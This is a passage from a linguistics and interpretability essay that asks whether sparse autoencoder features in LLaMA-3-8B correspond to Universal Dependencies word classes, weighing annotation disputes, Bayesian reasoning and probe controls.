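W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, so it is usually called the Duhem–Quine thesis. Kyle Stanford's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023), illustrates it with two episodes from astronomy. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's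 theory. A linguist who blames the dictionary for a missing noun feature could be right, as astronomers were about Uranus, or wrong, as they were about Mercury.

Quine concluded that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others. Larry Laudan replied that this may be psychologically possible without being reasonable. Stanford finds the reply incomplete, because Quine thought the principles of good reasoning could be revised too. A more practical answer is to test the other beliefs separately, which *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends as a general response to Duhem. Just as astronomers could look for Neptune with a telescope, researchers can check whether a dictionary finds categories they know are there.

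### How much a mismatch should change someone's mind

Even when a mismatch refutes no single assumption, it can make some of them less likely. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the model has a general noun category. Suppose that when $G$ is true, the dictionary isolates the category in one feature 30% of the time, and that when $G$ is false, some feature matches the noun label by accident 5% of the time. A mismatch then has a probability of 0.70 if $G$ is true and 0.95 if it is false. For someone who starts from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

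$$P(G \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.5}{0.70 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.42$$

$$P(G \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.5}{0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

The mismatch has little effect on the probability that the category exists, because it was likely either way. A match is six times as likely if the category exists as if it does not, so it raises that probability a lot. With a dictionary that isolates the category 90% of the time, a mismatch would lower the probability from 50% to about 10%.

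| Belief in $G$ beforehand | After a mismatch, 30% dictionary | After a match, 30% dictionary | After a mismatch, 90% dictionary | After a match, 90% dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 40% | 1% | 67% |
| 50% | 42% | 86% | 10% | 95% |
| 90% | 87% | 98% | 49% | 99% |

With the weaker dictionary, a mismatch barely shifts the confidence of a believer in general categories who starts at 90% or a sceptic who starts at 10%, so each can reasonably feel that it changes nothing. With the stronger dictionary, a mismatch lowers the believer's confidence to 49%.

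The same calculation shows that a mismatch makes every assumption a little less credible but does not, on its own, refute any of them. Suppose the 30% is the product of three independent probabilities: 0.8 that the model would store the category as a direction, 0.5 that the dictionary would isolate that direction, and 0.75 that the labels and the score would reveal the match. Suppose also that accidental matches do not depend on any of these. Starting from even odds on $G$, a mismatch lowers the first probability from 80% to 76%, the second from 50% to 41%, and the third from 75% to 70%.

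Repeating the test helps only if the failures have different causes. Five independent mismatches with the 30% dictionary would lower belief in $G$ from 50% to about 18%. But if the model stores nouns along a curve, five dictionaries of the same design may all fail for that reason, and the fifth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Michael Strevens argues in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) that this kind of calculation, the standard Bayesian answer to Duhem, begs the question against those who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and he offers a different Bayesian solution. In the noun example, the result also depends heavily on the dictionary's reliability, which has to be measured. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that different designs recovered between 7% and 43% of the true features in realistic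 synthetic data, so 30% is not an absurd guess.

### Matches that both views expect

A match was strong evidence in the example because accidental matches were rare. They would be much more common for a class that consists of a few fixed words. Suppose *the* accounts for 60% of the determiners in a text, and a feature fires only on *the*. Its precision for the label "determiner" is 1, its recall is 0.6, and its F1 is 0.75. By the 0.4 threshold in *Tree SAE*, it would count as a determiner feature, although it detects only one word.

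A construction grammarian would expect a feature for *the* as much as anyone. If the chance of a match without a general category is 25% instead of 5%, a match raises belief in the category only from 50% to 55%. At 30%, a match has no effect, because it is equally likely with or without the category.

Bondielli and colleagues warn that a small group of features, each tied to one word form, can cover a class with few members even if the model has no abstraction for the class. In their test sentences where the determiner was always *the*, the determiner features showed a single activation value, and more structure appeared only when the determiner varied. They conclude that the number of features a category needs mainly reflects how varied its words are. Adpositions needing fewer features than nouns is therefore poor evidence that the model has a more unified category of adpositions.

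Made-up nouns would make a better test. Suppose a feature fires on *blicket* after *the*, as the subject of a passive, and with a plural ending. That feature cannot be a memorised list of words, and on a strictly construction-specific view, there is no reason to expect one feature in all three contexts.

### Discovering concepts instead of testing for them

Peng and colleagues argue that researchers have been using sparse autoencoders for the wrong job, because sparse features are better suited to discovering concepts that a researcher could not have specified than to acting on concepts already specified. They cite an evaluation by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In another evaluation, with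 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder did. Peng and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder did worse because its reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations.

Their main examples of success are searches where nobody knew the answer in advance. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in *grab it*. A feature for *rabbit* was active before the model began the second line, which ended in *rabbit*. The model had apparently planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. A researcher with a fixed list of concepts would probably not have checked for *rabbit* at that point.

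"Noun" and "subject" are known concepts in this sense, so on this account a poor match is unsurprising whichever theory of grammar is right. A feature for the words between a plural subject and its verb, like the one Solinsky and Pakhomov studied, is closer to a discovery, because the idea is easy to understand once described but was not on the list of labels. Peng and colleagues do not claim that sparse features are useless for known concepts, and they acknowledge that results there are improving.

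Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and doubt that human concepts fit models. One example is a unit that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, with $M$ for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. Similarly, we could call a feature that covers most nouns and some adjectives $\text{noun}_M$, and try to explain why it fires on *sick* instead of treating that as an error.

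They consider the objection that existing words are enough, since people can always describe an unfamiliar concept at greater length. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. The objection is stronger for grammar than for many other subjects, because linguists already have several vocabularies for it. A feature that matches no UD label may still match the description "fills the subject slot of a passive". A mismatch with a treebank is therefore weak evidence that a model's categories are alien to people.

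Pierucci and colleagues consider features for which humans have no adequate concept. They idealise a model's internal states as an infinite set and prove that the possible distinctions among those states outnumber the finite descriptions. Most of those distinctions are arbitrary, though, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any that people cannot describe.

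### When no result counts against a feature

If we use these ideas to turn every mismatch into a new concept, no mismatch can count against a feature, and nobody can test the feature's interpretation. Suppose a feature fires on *dog*, *quickly* and full stops. A construction grammarian could invent a construction that unites them, and someone drawn to the idea of alien concepts could say that the model represents a connection that humans cannot see. Defenders of general categories can likewise protect their view by blaming every mismatch on the dictionary.

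*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives the claim that the seasons change when Zeus feels like it as an example of an explanation compatible with any weather. By contrast, the Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, which the seasons in Australia refute. Similarly, "This feature tracks whatever the model finds useful" is compatible with any pattern of firing, but "This feature fires on passive subjects, including made-up nouns, and on no other nouns" could turn out to be false, for example if the feature also fired on active subjects.

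Gershman (2019) points out that extra hypotheses can lead to discoveries, as with Neptune, so they are not always evasions. The Neptune hypothesis was respectable because astronomers could look for the planet.

One check on sparse features is to try the method where the correct categories are known. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on sentences from a simple artificial English whose grammar fixes the word classes. Autoencoders that kept the $k$ largest activations had a feature for every part of speech, while those with the $\lVert z \rVert_1$ penalty consistently failed to yield interpretable features. Since more than 99% of the models' sentences were grammatical, the mismatch in the second case came from the dictionary. But when Menon and colleagues fixed the adjective feature at values from strongly negative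 to strongly positive, the mix of word classes in the output hardly changed, which shows that a feature can match a category without being part of how the model uses it.

Another check is to train a dictionary with the labels. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with supervised ones, whose loss also rewards features for matching known concepts such as "*see* as the verb". Both kinds reconstructed the activations well, but the supervised features matched the concepts better. If a supervised dictionary isolated nouns in LLaMA-3-8B and an ordinary one did not, the activations would contain the information in a usable form, and the mismatch would be weak evidence about whether the model had learned the category. The model might still not use the supervised feature's direction, since the labels helped to choose it.

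Researchers can test a score by applying it to dictionaries of known quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect dictionary, built from the true features of synthetic data, and damaged ones with random or shuffled weights. A score that gives both kinds similar results cannot detect a match. Researchers can also look for noun features in untrained models to estimate how often matches arise by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) recommends this control for interpretability scores in general. Bondielli and colleagues ran a related control by assigning each word a random class. Their probe reached an accuracy of 0.54 on the random classes and 0.88 on the real ones, so memorising words explains some but not all of its success.

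An interpretation should also hold for new data and new models. Peng and colleagues note that once a feature has suggested a concept, people can annotate texts for the concept directly, without relying on the feature. For a proposed class of passive subjects, annotators could mark new sentences without seeing the activations. Their labels would show whether the feature tracks the class, though not whether the model uses it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares copies of a model that differ only in their random starting weights. Attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) with the same behaviour emerged at similar times in training, but often in different positions. Likewise, a second copy of a model should have a feature that behaves like the proposed one, though it may be elsewhere in the dictionary.

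A feature can pass such tests even if nobody can name it. Pierucci and colleagues require that researchers can find the feature repeatedly, that changing it has specific effects, and that it stays stable even when descriptions of it vary. A feature that fires on *dog*, *quickly* and full stops would fail if it appeared in only one dictionary.

These checks work best if researchers say beforehand what results would change their minds. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to list their assumptions and to test each one or state what finding would count against it. None of the ten papers they examined closely tested its assumptions in a way that could have refuted them, although three had a partial check. For nouns, a defender of general categories could agree to give up the claim that a model has a general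 noun category if a dictionary that finds 90% of known categories shows no noun feature. A construction grammarian could agree to give up the claim that a feature represents passive subjects if it fires just as strongly on nouns in other slots.

Some rival interpretations may remain after all of this. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that many incompatible explanations of the same network can satisfy the same strict causal criteria. For example, a general noun direction and a family of narrower features might both predict every result so far. Researchers would then need sentences for which the two predict different behaviour.

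## Evidence about the annotation: how treebank categories are chosen and disputed

A mismatch counts against a sparse feature only if the treebank's label is right. A label can be wrong because an annotator made a mistake, such as tagging *lunch* as a verb. A label that follows the guidelines can also be disputed, because the designers of the scheme could have drawn the boundary elsewhere. Annotator mistakes are too rare to explain most mismatches, but choosing a different scheme can remove a mismatch.

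### The aims behind UD

De Marneffe and colleagues want UD to serve grammatical research, the interpretation of meaning and practical language processing in all languages. They therefore favour simple trees that look alike when two languages express the same thing by different means. English uses a preposition in *the dog chased the cat from the room*, while Finnish adds the ending *-sta* to the word for "room" (*koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*). If *from* were the head of *from the room*, the English tree would link the verb to a preposition, but the Finnish tree could not, because Finnish has no separate word for *from* here. UD instead makes *from* a dependent of *room*, like a case ending written as a separate word, so both trees link the verb directly to the word for "room".

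Auxiliaries and subordinating conjunctions are dependents of content words for the same reason. As a result, the trees show who did what to whom but often omit details of how words group into phrases. The line between function words and content words can also be unclear. In Swedish, "she could sing" is *hon kunde sjunga*, without the infinitive marker *att*, so *kunde* ("could") is an auxiliary and *sjunga* ("sing") heads the sentence. "She liked to sing" requires *att*, so *gillade* ("liked") is a main verb and heads the sentence. With *började* ("began"), *att* is optional, but annotators must pick one analysis, and their choice determines which word heads the sentence. A feature for auxiliaries that was moderately active on *började* might describe Swedish better than either label.

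UD's word classes usually record how a word behaves in general, not what it does in one sentence, so *sick* remains an adjective in *the sick need care*. De Marneffe and colleagues reason that if the class always followed from the word's role, it would add nothing to the relation that annotators already record. *So* stays an adverb even when it links two clauses much as *and* does. But *butter* becomes a verb in *you should butter your bread* because it takes verb endings there, and *that* has separate tags as a relative pronoun and as a subordinating conjunction because the two uses are too different. Representing the role of *sick* in the current sentence would probably help a language model predict the next word, but a feature for that role would not match the UD tag, which leaves the role out by design.

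### The same sentence in Surface-Syntactic UD

Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD), which Kim Gerdes and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the 17 word classes but usually makes function words the heads. Here is *she has slept on the sofa* in both schemes:

| Word | Head and relation in UD | Head and relation in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| she | slept, nsubj (subject) | has, subj (subject) |
| has | slept, aux (auxiliary) | none, root |
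| slept | none, root | has, comp:aux (complement of an auxiliary) |
| on | sofa, case | slept, mod (modifier) |
| the | sofa, det | sofa, det |
| sofa | slept, obl | on, comp:obj (object) |

Only *the* has the same head and relation in both trees. Yet Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026) say in *AfriSUD*, a collection of treebanks for nine African languages, that fixed rules can convert either scheme into the other. The two trees therefore describe much the same facts about the sentence. Buzaaba and colleagues chose SUD partly because many Bantu languages have separate words for tense, aspect and mood, and SUD can show the structural role of these words directly.

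Suppose a feature fires on the head of every main clause, using SUD's definition of a head. In this sentence, it fires on *has*. A researcher with only UD labels would record an error because the UD head is *slept*, even though the feature perfectly tracks a standard definition of a head.

Artur Kulmizev and colleagues compared the two schemes in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020). They trained probes to recover dependency trees from BERT and ELMo, two early language models, in 13 languages. For both models, the probes recovered UD trees more accurately overall, though the advantage varied by language and layer. Its size correlated with differences in tree shape, so it may partly reflect which shapes the probe recovers easily. Because the models are old, the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method of scoring the same activations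 against two schemes would also work for sparse features.

### Checking UD against the world's languages

UD's designers have asked whether its categories are the right ones for comparing languages. In *Constructions and Strategies in Universal Dependencies*, Nivre (2025) proposes checking UD against *Morphosyntax*, William Croft's 2022 survey of the world's constructions. In this project, a "construction" is a function that any language might express, such as saying what kind of thing someone is, and a "strategy" is a grammatical means of expressing that function. Good annotation would show when two languages share a construction and when their strategies differ.

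"Ivan is a dancer" passes this check. English and Swedish use a copula, while Russian puts the two nouns together (*Ivan tancor*). In all three UD trees, *Ivan* is the subject of the word for "dancer", and the English and Swedish trees add a copula. Possession fails the check, because in *she has a book*, *she* is the subject and *book* the object, but in the Finnish equivalent, *hänellä on kirja* (roughly "at her is book"), the subject is the word for "book". Almost nothing in the two trees shows that the sentences express the same function.

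Croft rejects general categories, but he joined Nivre in carrying out the first two parts of the review. In *Reference and Modification in Universal Dependencies* (Nivre and Croft, 2025), they went through the ways languages refer to things and modify nouns, and asked how UD would annotate each one. UD could represent almost all of them, but its categories did not always line up with the functions. In *Verbal Predication Constructions in Universal Dependencies* (Croft and Nivre, 2025), they found that UD could represent all the major constructions with verbs, but that its criteria for subjects and objects were not fully coherent. They propose changes such as these:

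| Example | Current UD labels | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| *five books*, *all books*, *many books*, *the third day* | *Five* is a numeral, *all* a determiner and *third* an adjective; *many* is a determiner in the guidelines but an adjective in some treebanks | Put all four in a new class, QNT |
| *a pound of sugar*, Swedish *ett kilo socker* | *Pound* is the head in English, but *socker* ("sugar") is the head in Swedish | Make "sugar" the head in both |
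| *her mother*, French *sa mère* | The possessive is a nominal modifier in English and a determiner in French | Use nominal modifier in both |
| *she gave Peter the book* | *Peter* has a relation of its own, indirect object | Treat *Peter* as an object, with a subtype for recipients |

A feature that fired on *five*, *all*, *many* and *third* would span three of UD's current classes. If UD adopted the first proposal, the same feature could match a single class, even though the model and the dictionary had not changed. The changes would require a new version of UD. Nivre and Croft want others to evaluate them too, because the scheme must also work for describing single languages, for non-experts and for computers.

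The category "subject" raises a similar problem in ergative languages, which mark the patient of a transitive verb the same way as the only participant of an intransitive one. In Yuwaalaraay, an Australian language, "woman" in "the woman didn't run" has the same case as "man" in "the snake bit the man", while "snake" takes a different ending. According to UD's website, the agent, here the snake, is always the subject. De Marneffe and colleagues make an exception for languages such as Dyirbal, where syntax follows the same grouping as case marking, and label the patient as the subject. A feature for agents would therefore match "subject" in Dyirbal under the website's rule and "object" under theirs. Croft and Nivre would label the agent as the subject in all ordinary transitive clauses.

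UD's subtypes sometimes make finer distinctions than its 37 basic relations. UD labels passive subjects nsubj:pass, so a feature for passive subjects would match an existing UD label. A researcher who dropped the subtypes would see the same feature as covering a small part of "subject".

### One word with three tags

School grammar treats *after* as a preposition in *after lunch*, a subordinating conjunction in *after we ate* and an adverb in *soon after*. According to Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags*, a word that introduces both noun phrases and clauses should keep a single tag if one use clearly dominates, but the tag may change with the use if both are equally regular.

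English treebanks give *after* three different tags, depending on how it is used. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for GUM, the treebank that Bondielli and colleagues used, list it 139 times as an adposition, 93 times as a subordinating conjunction and twice as an adverb, for example in *a day after, we counted how many spores were still alive*. The statistics for PUD, another English treebank, also list it as an adverb in *shortly after*. *Soon after* has the same structure, so *after* is an adverb there too.

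Huddleston and Pullum (2019), in *Modern and traditional descriptive approaches*, defend the analysis of *after* as a preposition in all three uses, which they adopted in their *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*. They point out that verbs, nouns and adjectives can differ in what follows them without changing class. *Know*, for example, is a verb in *I know him*, *I know he left* and *I know*. Traditional grammarians do not allow this for prepositions, so they have to posit several words with the same spelling and pronunciation and essentially the same meaning.

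Their other main argument is that *after he resigned* can appear wherever *after his resignation* can, and nowhere else, as one would expect if both were preposition phrases. Phrases built around the noun *crease* and the verb *crease*, which do belong to different classes, appear in quite different places. If *after* belonged to two classes, the identical distribution of its phrases would be a coincidence.

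Not all linguists accept this division. *Under the bed* (Dubinsky 2001), a post to a linguistics mailing list, describes an article arguing that temporal "prepositions" in modern English occupy the same slot as complementizers, words like *that* which introduce a clause. UD's division suits its purpose of comparing languages, since *after* may correspond to a case ending in another language when it comes before a noun, and to a conjunction when it comes before a clause. The Penn Treebank, an older English treebank, uses a single tag, IN, for both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, according to Universal Dependencies' *POS tags*, an earlier version of the guidelines.

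These choices have a large effect on scores. GUM contains 234 uses of *after*, and UD tags 139 of them as adpositions. A hypothetical feature that fires on all 234 has a precision of 139/234, or 0.59, against UD's label. One that fires only on the 139 has a recall of 0.59 against the Cambridge label.

| Feature | Score for "adposition" in UD | Score for "preposition" in the Cambridge scheme |
|---|---|---|
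| Fires on every *after* | Precision 0.59, recall 1, F1 0.75 | Precision 1, recall 1, F1 1 |
| Fires only on *after* before a noun phrase | Precision 1, recall 1, F1 1 | Precision 1, recall 0.59, F1 0.75 |

Each feature matches one scheme perfectly and the other imperfectly. Other words raise the same problem as *after*. Eight of the ten most frequent subordinating conjunctions in GUM also occur as adpositions (*if*, *as*, *because*, *for*, *of*, *by*, *in* and *after*), and these make up 46% of all the treebank's subordinating conjunctions. The overlap that Bondielli and colleagues found between features for the two classes may therefore come from a boundary that other grammarians would not draw.

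Huddleston and Pullum's Cambridge scheme classes *after* and *because* as prepositions even before clauses, but keeps *that* and *whether* apart as subordinators, because they mark a clause as subordinate without adding a meaning as *after* does. *That* alone accounts for 27% of GUM's subordinating conjunctions. A feature active on *after lunch*, *after we ate* and *because we ate*, but not on *that* in *I know that we ate*, would favour the Cambridge analysis. A feature active on *that* and on *after* before clauses, but not on *after lunch*, would favour UD's. Neither scheme would have a class for a feature active on all of these.

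Researchers could run this comparison on a treebank that uses the Cambridge categories. *CGELBank Annotation Manual v1.1* (Reynolds, Schneider and Arora, 2023) describes one with nine word classes instead of UD's 17. It counts pronouns and proper nouns as nouns, and auxiliaries as verbs. A feature that fires on *dog*, *London* and *she* would merge three UD classes but match one class in CGELBank. CGELBank's boundaries can also be disputed. Reynolds and colleagues had to settle questions that the grammar leaves open, such as whether *certain* is always an adjective, and they depart from the grammar in a few places where they think it is mistaken.

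### Mistakes and debatable cases

Christopher Manning, one of UD's designers, estimated how many apparent errors come from the labels in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011). Automatic taggers agreed with the Penn Treebank on about 97% of words, and Manning examined a sample of 100 disagreements:

| Source of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The tagger was wrong | 44.5% |
| The treebank was inconsistent or had no clear standard | 28% |
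| The treebank's label was plainly wrong | 15.5% |
| The right label was unclear or underspecified | 12% |

More than half of the disagreements thus involved a problem with the labels, but most of these problems were not plain mistakes. Since the tagger disagreed with the treebank on only about 3% of words, these problems affected less than 2% of the text. The true share is higher, because a tagger trained on a treebank can reproduce its mistakes, which then don't show up as disagreements.

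In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (2014), Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard found that annotators confused the same word classes in different kinds of text and, to some extent, in different languages, which random slips would not explain. Most disagreements were over cases where either choice could reasonably be defended. Even when annotators worked without guidelines, only 2% of their choices had no linguistic motivation.

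More recent figures come from the African treebanks. Buzaaba and colleagues had enough sentences with two independent annotations to measure agreement in four languages. The annotators chose the same word class for 97% of tokens in Runyankore, 95% in Efik, 90% in Kinyarwanda and 82% in Yorùbá. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

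Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the annotators assigned classes at random, using each class as often as they actually did. For Yorùbá, $p_o$ is 0.82 and $\kappa$ is 0.79, so chance would produce agreement on about 14% of tokens. Agreement on both the head and the relation was lower, from 76% in Kinyarwanda to 95% in Runyankore.

The difficult cases often involve one form with several functions. *Gukora* in Kinyarwanda can be the verb "to do" or a noun for the act of doing, and Yorùbá *ni* can be a copula, a main verb or a conjunction. The teams resolved such cases through discussion, so the final treebank gives each one a single label and does not record the doubt. Some corpora record some of the uncertainty. UCREL's *BNC2 POS-tagging Manual* includes ambiguity tags, which give two possible classes where the automatic tagger for the British National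 Corpus could not reliably distinguish them.

Random errors on this scale cannot explain why a dictionary needs dozens of features to cover the nouns. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the 200 nouns in a text, and the annotators miss six of them and wrongly tag six other words as nouns. The feature's precision and recall are both 194/200, or 0.97. A feature that fires only on nouns for people has low recall for some other reason. By contrast, the choice of label at a boundary such as the one between adpositions and subordinating conjunctions affects a large share of the words in the smaller class.

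According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*, annotators assigned GUM's relations directly in UD, but they assigned word classes in another scheme, and a program converted these to UD. A mismatch between a feature and a GUM word class may therefore come from a conversion rule rather than an annotator's judgement about that word in that sentence.

### Labels for whole constructions

UD has a label for an object and a label for a question word, but none for a question. Weissweiler, Böbel and colleagues (2024), in *UCxn*, propose to add such labels on top of the existing annotation. They tried this for five families of constructions in ten languages:

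| Family | English example |
|---|---|
| Interrogatives | *Is she coming?* |
| Existentials | *There are yaks in Tibet* |
| Conditionals | *Had he stayed, he would have seen it* |
| Resultatives | *They painted the door red* |
| Noun–preposition–noun (NPN) | *day after day* |

Weissweiler and colleagues wrote search patterns that find a construction by its words, word classes and relations. They labelled each match on its highest word in the UD tree. In *You have a pencil?*, for instance, *have* carries the label "Interrogative-Polar-Direct", meaning a direct yes-or-no question. In an English treebank of about 17,000 sentences, the searches found 1,117 interrogatives, 762 conditionals, 472 existentials and 21 NPNs.

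The NPN search was almost the same in every language, because the construction is defined by its form, a noun repeated with a preposition in between, and UD records form. Other families depend on meaning and were harder to find. *I hammered the metal flat* is a resultative because the hammering made the metal flat, but *I left the door open* is not, because the door was already open. UD gives both sentences the same structure, so a search of UD structure alone cannot separate them. Weissweiler and colleagues gave up counting resultatives in every language except Chinese, where the treebank already had a special label for them.

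A feature for NPNs and a feature for resultatives would both lack a UD label. The NPN feature corresponds to a combination of existing labels, so a researcher who searches for combinations could find the match. No combination of existing labels can define the resultative feature, so it would look like an arbitrary selection from a larger group of sentences. A construction grammarian would predict both kinds of feature.

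UCxn makes some of these predictions testable, within limits. Its labels come from searches over UD trees, so they inherit UD's errors and are not independent evidence against UD's categories. The searches also produce false matches, including many for existentials and conditionals in some languages. Each label is attached to a single word, so a feature active throughout a question would score badly unless the researcher first extended the label to the whole clause.

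### Why annotators agree

None of this makes treebank labels arbitrary. UD, SUD and the Cambridge scheme disagree about which word heads *on the sofa* and how to classify *after*, but all three count *sofa* as a noun and *slept* as a verb. A scheme that compromises between several purposes can still track real distinctions, because its designers chose among analyses that fit how words behave. Someone who doubts general categories has to explain why people with different theories and languages make so many of the same distinctions, and why two annotators working separately agree on most tokens.

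Training explains part of the agreement between annotators, because people can follow even an arbitrary rule consistently. A trained UD annotator will tag *sick* as an adjective in *the sick need care*, whatever they think it is. But training cannot explain why annotators without guidelines made so few unmotivated choices in the study by Plank and colleagues. Those annotators may have shared ideas from school grammar.

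Frequent words also explain some of the agreement between annotators. GUM tags *of* as an adposition in 6,241 of its 6,390 uses, so someone who always chose that tag would be right 98% of the time without analysing the sentence. Kappa corrects for how common each class is, but not for how predictable each word's tag is. Agreement on rare or invented words such as *blicket* would be more informative, because annotators could not rely on a remembered tag.

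Even that agreement would show only that words fall into clusters, which Croft explains by similarity of function. Where annotators disagree may be more informative. If English has general categories with a few irregular members, annotators should disagree mainly about particular words, whatever construction they appear in. If categories belong to constructions, annotators should disagree mainly about certain constructions, and even ordinary adjectives like *poor* and *young* should be hard to classify in *the poor* and *the young*, where no noun follows.

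## Evidence from comparing features with labels

In a September 2026 study, Bondielli and colleagues compared sparse features from LLaMA-3-8B with all 17 UD word classes and found no single noun feature. They ran the sentences of GUM, a corpus of 252,284 words and punctuation marks, through the model and took the activation vectors at layer 30, close to its output. They then used a dictionary of 131,072 features to turn each vector into a list of active features. All but 826 of these features were active somewhere in GUM. The word classes were easy to recover from combinations of features, but much of this success may come from the identity of the words rather than from any grammatical category.

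### A group of features for each word class

For each class, Bondielli and colleagues trained a probe to separate its words from all others. The probe gives every feature a weight, and a positive weight means that the feature's activity counts in favour of the class. They ranked the features by weight and went down the list until at least one feature so far was active on 95% of the words in the class. If $T_c$ is the set of words in class $c$, and $a_i(t)$ is the activation on word $t$ of the feature ranked $i$-th, the coverage of the top $k$ features is

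$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\left|\{\,t \in T_c : \max(a_1(t), \dots, a_k(t)) > 0\,\}\right|}{|T_c|}$$

The numerator is the number of words in the class on which at least one of the $k$ features is active. For nouns, coverage reaches 95% at $k = 34$.

This number is an upper limit on how many features are needed to cover 95% of the nouns. A feature that is active on the same nouns as an earlier one still adds to the count, so a different selection might need fewer. Coverage also ignores activity on other classes, so a feature active on every word would cover all the nouns by itself.

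To see how well the groups keep the classes apart, Bondielli and colleagues turned to a part of GUM that they had not used to choose the features. They calculated $M_{c,c'}$, the share of words in class $c$ on which the group for class $c'$ is active, and from it a distinctiveness score:

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}$$

If words in class $c$ activate their own group and no other, the score is 1. If they activate all 17 groups equally often, it is 1/17, or about 0.06. The average over the classes was 0.27. Dividing $M_{c,c}$ by $D(c)$ gives the number of groups active on an average word of the class, which is easier to interpret:

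| Word class | Features in its group | Distinctiveness | Groups active on an average word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 34 | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Proper nouns | 60 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| Verbs | 52 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Adverbs | 72 | 0.22 | 4.4 |
| Interjections | 38 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| Adpositions | 16 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Determiners | 11 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Pronouns | 20 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| Auxiliaries | 28 | 0.30 | 3.2 |
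| Coordinating conjunctions | 4 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 17 | 0.22 | 4.4 |

An average noun activates the noun group and nearly two others. Coordinating conjunctions such as *and* and *or* activate more groups than nouns do, even though four features are enough to cover them, so a small group of features is not necessarily selective.

Bondielli and colleagues take a score of 1 to mean that a group's features fire only on words of its class, but the formula does not quite measure this. If the noun group fired on every verb, the score for verbs would fall and the score for nouns would stay the same.

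They also tested the groups on simple sentences such as *I see the dog* and *I walk*, built from 160 nouns and 20 verbs. Treating each active group as a guess about the word's class gave an average recall of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.19. An average word thus activated about five groups, one of which was usually its own. Some of the extra activity came from features that are active on the first token of any text. When they put "1." in front of a sentence, this activity moved from *I* to the numeral.

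Despite the overlap, the groups contain most of the information a probe needs to tell the classes apart. The groups contain 498 features in total, less than 0.4% of the dictionary, and 12% of those features belong to more than one group. A probe limited to the 498 features chose the right class for 87% of words, compared with 88% for a probe that used the whole dictionary. Accuracy fell to 69% when random features replaced half of the 498, and to 24% when they replaced all 498.

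A probe can succeed with overlapping groups because it weighs all the active features together. Suppose *after* activates features from the groups for adpositions and subordinating conjunctions. The probe can still choose the right label if another feature is active only when a clause is likely to follow. The model's activity therefore contains most of the information in UD's labels, even though no single feature corresponds to a label. But the probe needed the labels to learn how to combine the features, so its success does not show that the model combines them in the same way.

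### How much of the match comes from the words themselves?

A probe can score well by memorising that *of* is an adposition and *dog* a noun. To estimate how much this helps, Bondielli and colleagues use the control with random classes, an idea they take from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Each word keeps its random class throughout the text, so a probe that only memorises each word's class should do as well on the random classes as on the real ones.

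They also trained probes on the model's own activations at layer 30 and on its input embeddings. An input embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before it uses information from other tokens. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| What the probe receives | Classes | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, layer 30 | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
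| Original activations, layer 30 | Real | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Input embeddings | Real | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sparse features, layer 30 | Random | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The probe for sparse features can do better on the real classes than on random ones because *lamps* and *trucks* activate similar features, so what it learns about one helps it classify the other. With random classes, learning the class of *lamps* doesn't help it classify *trucks*.

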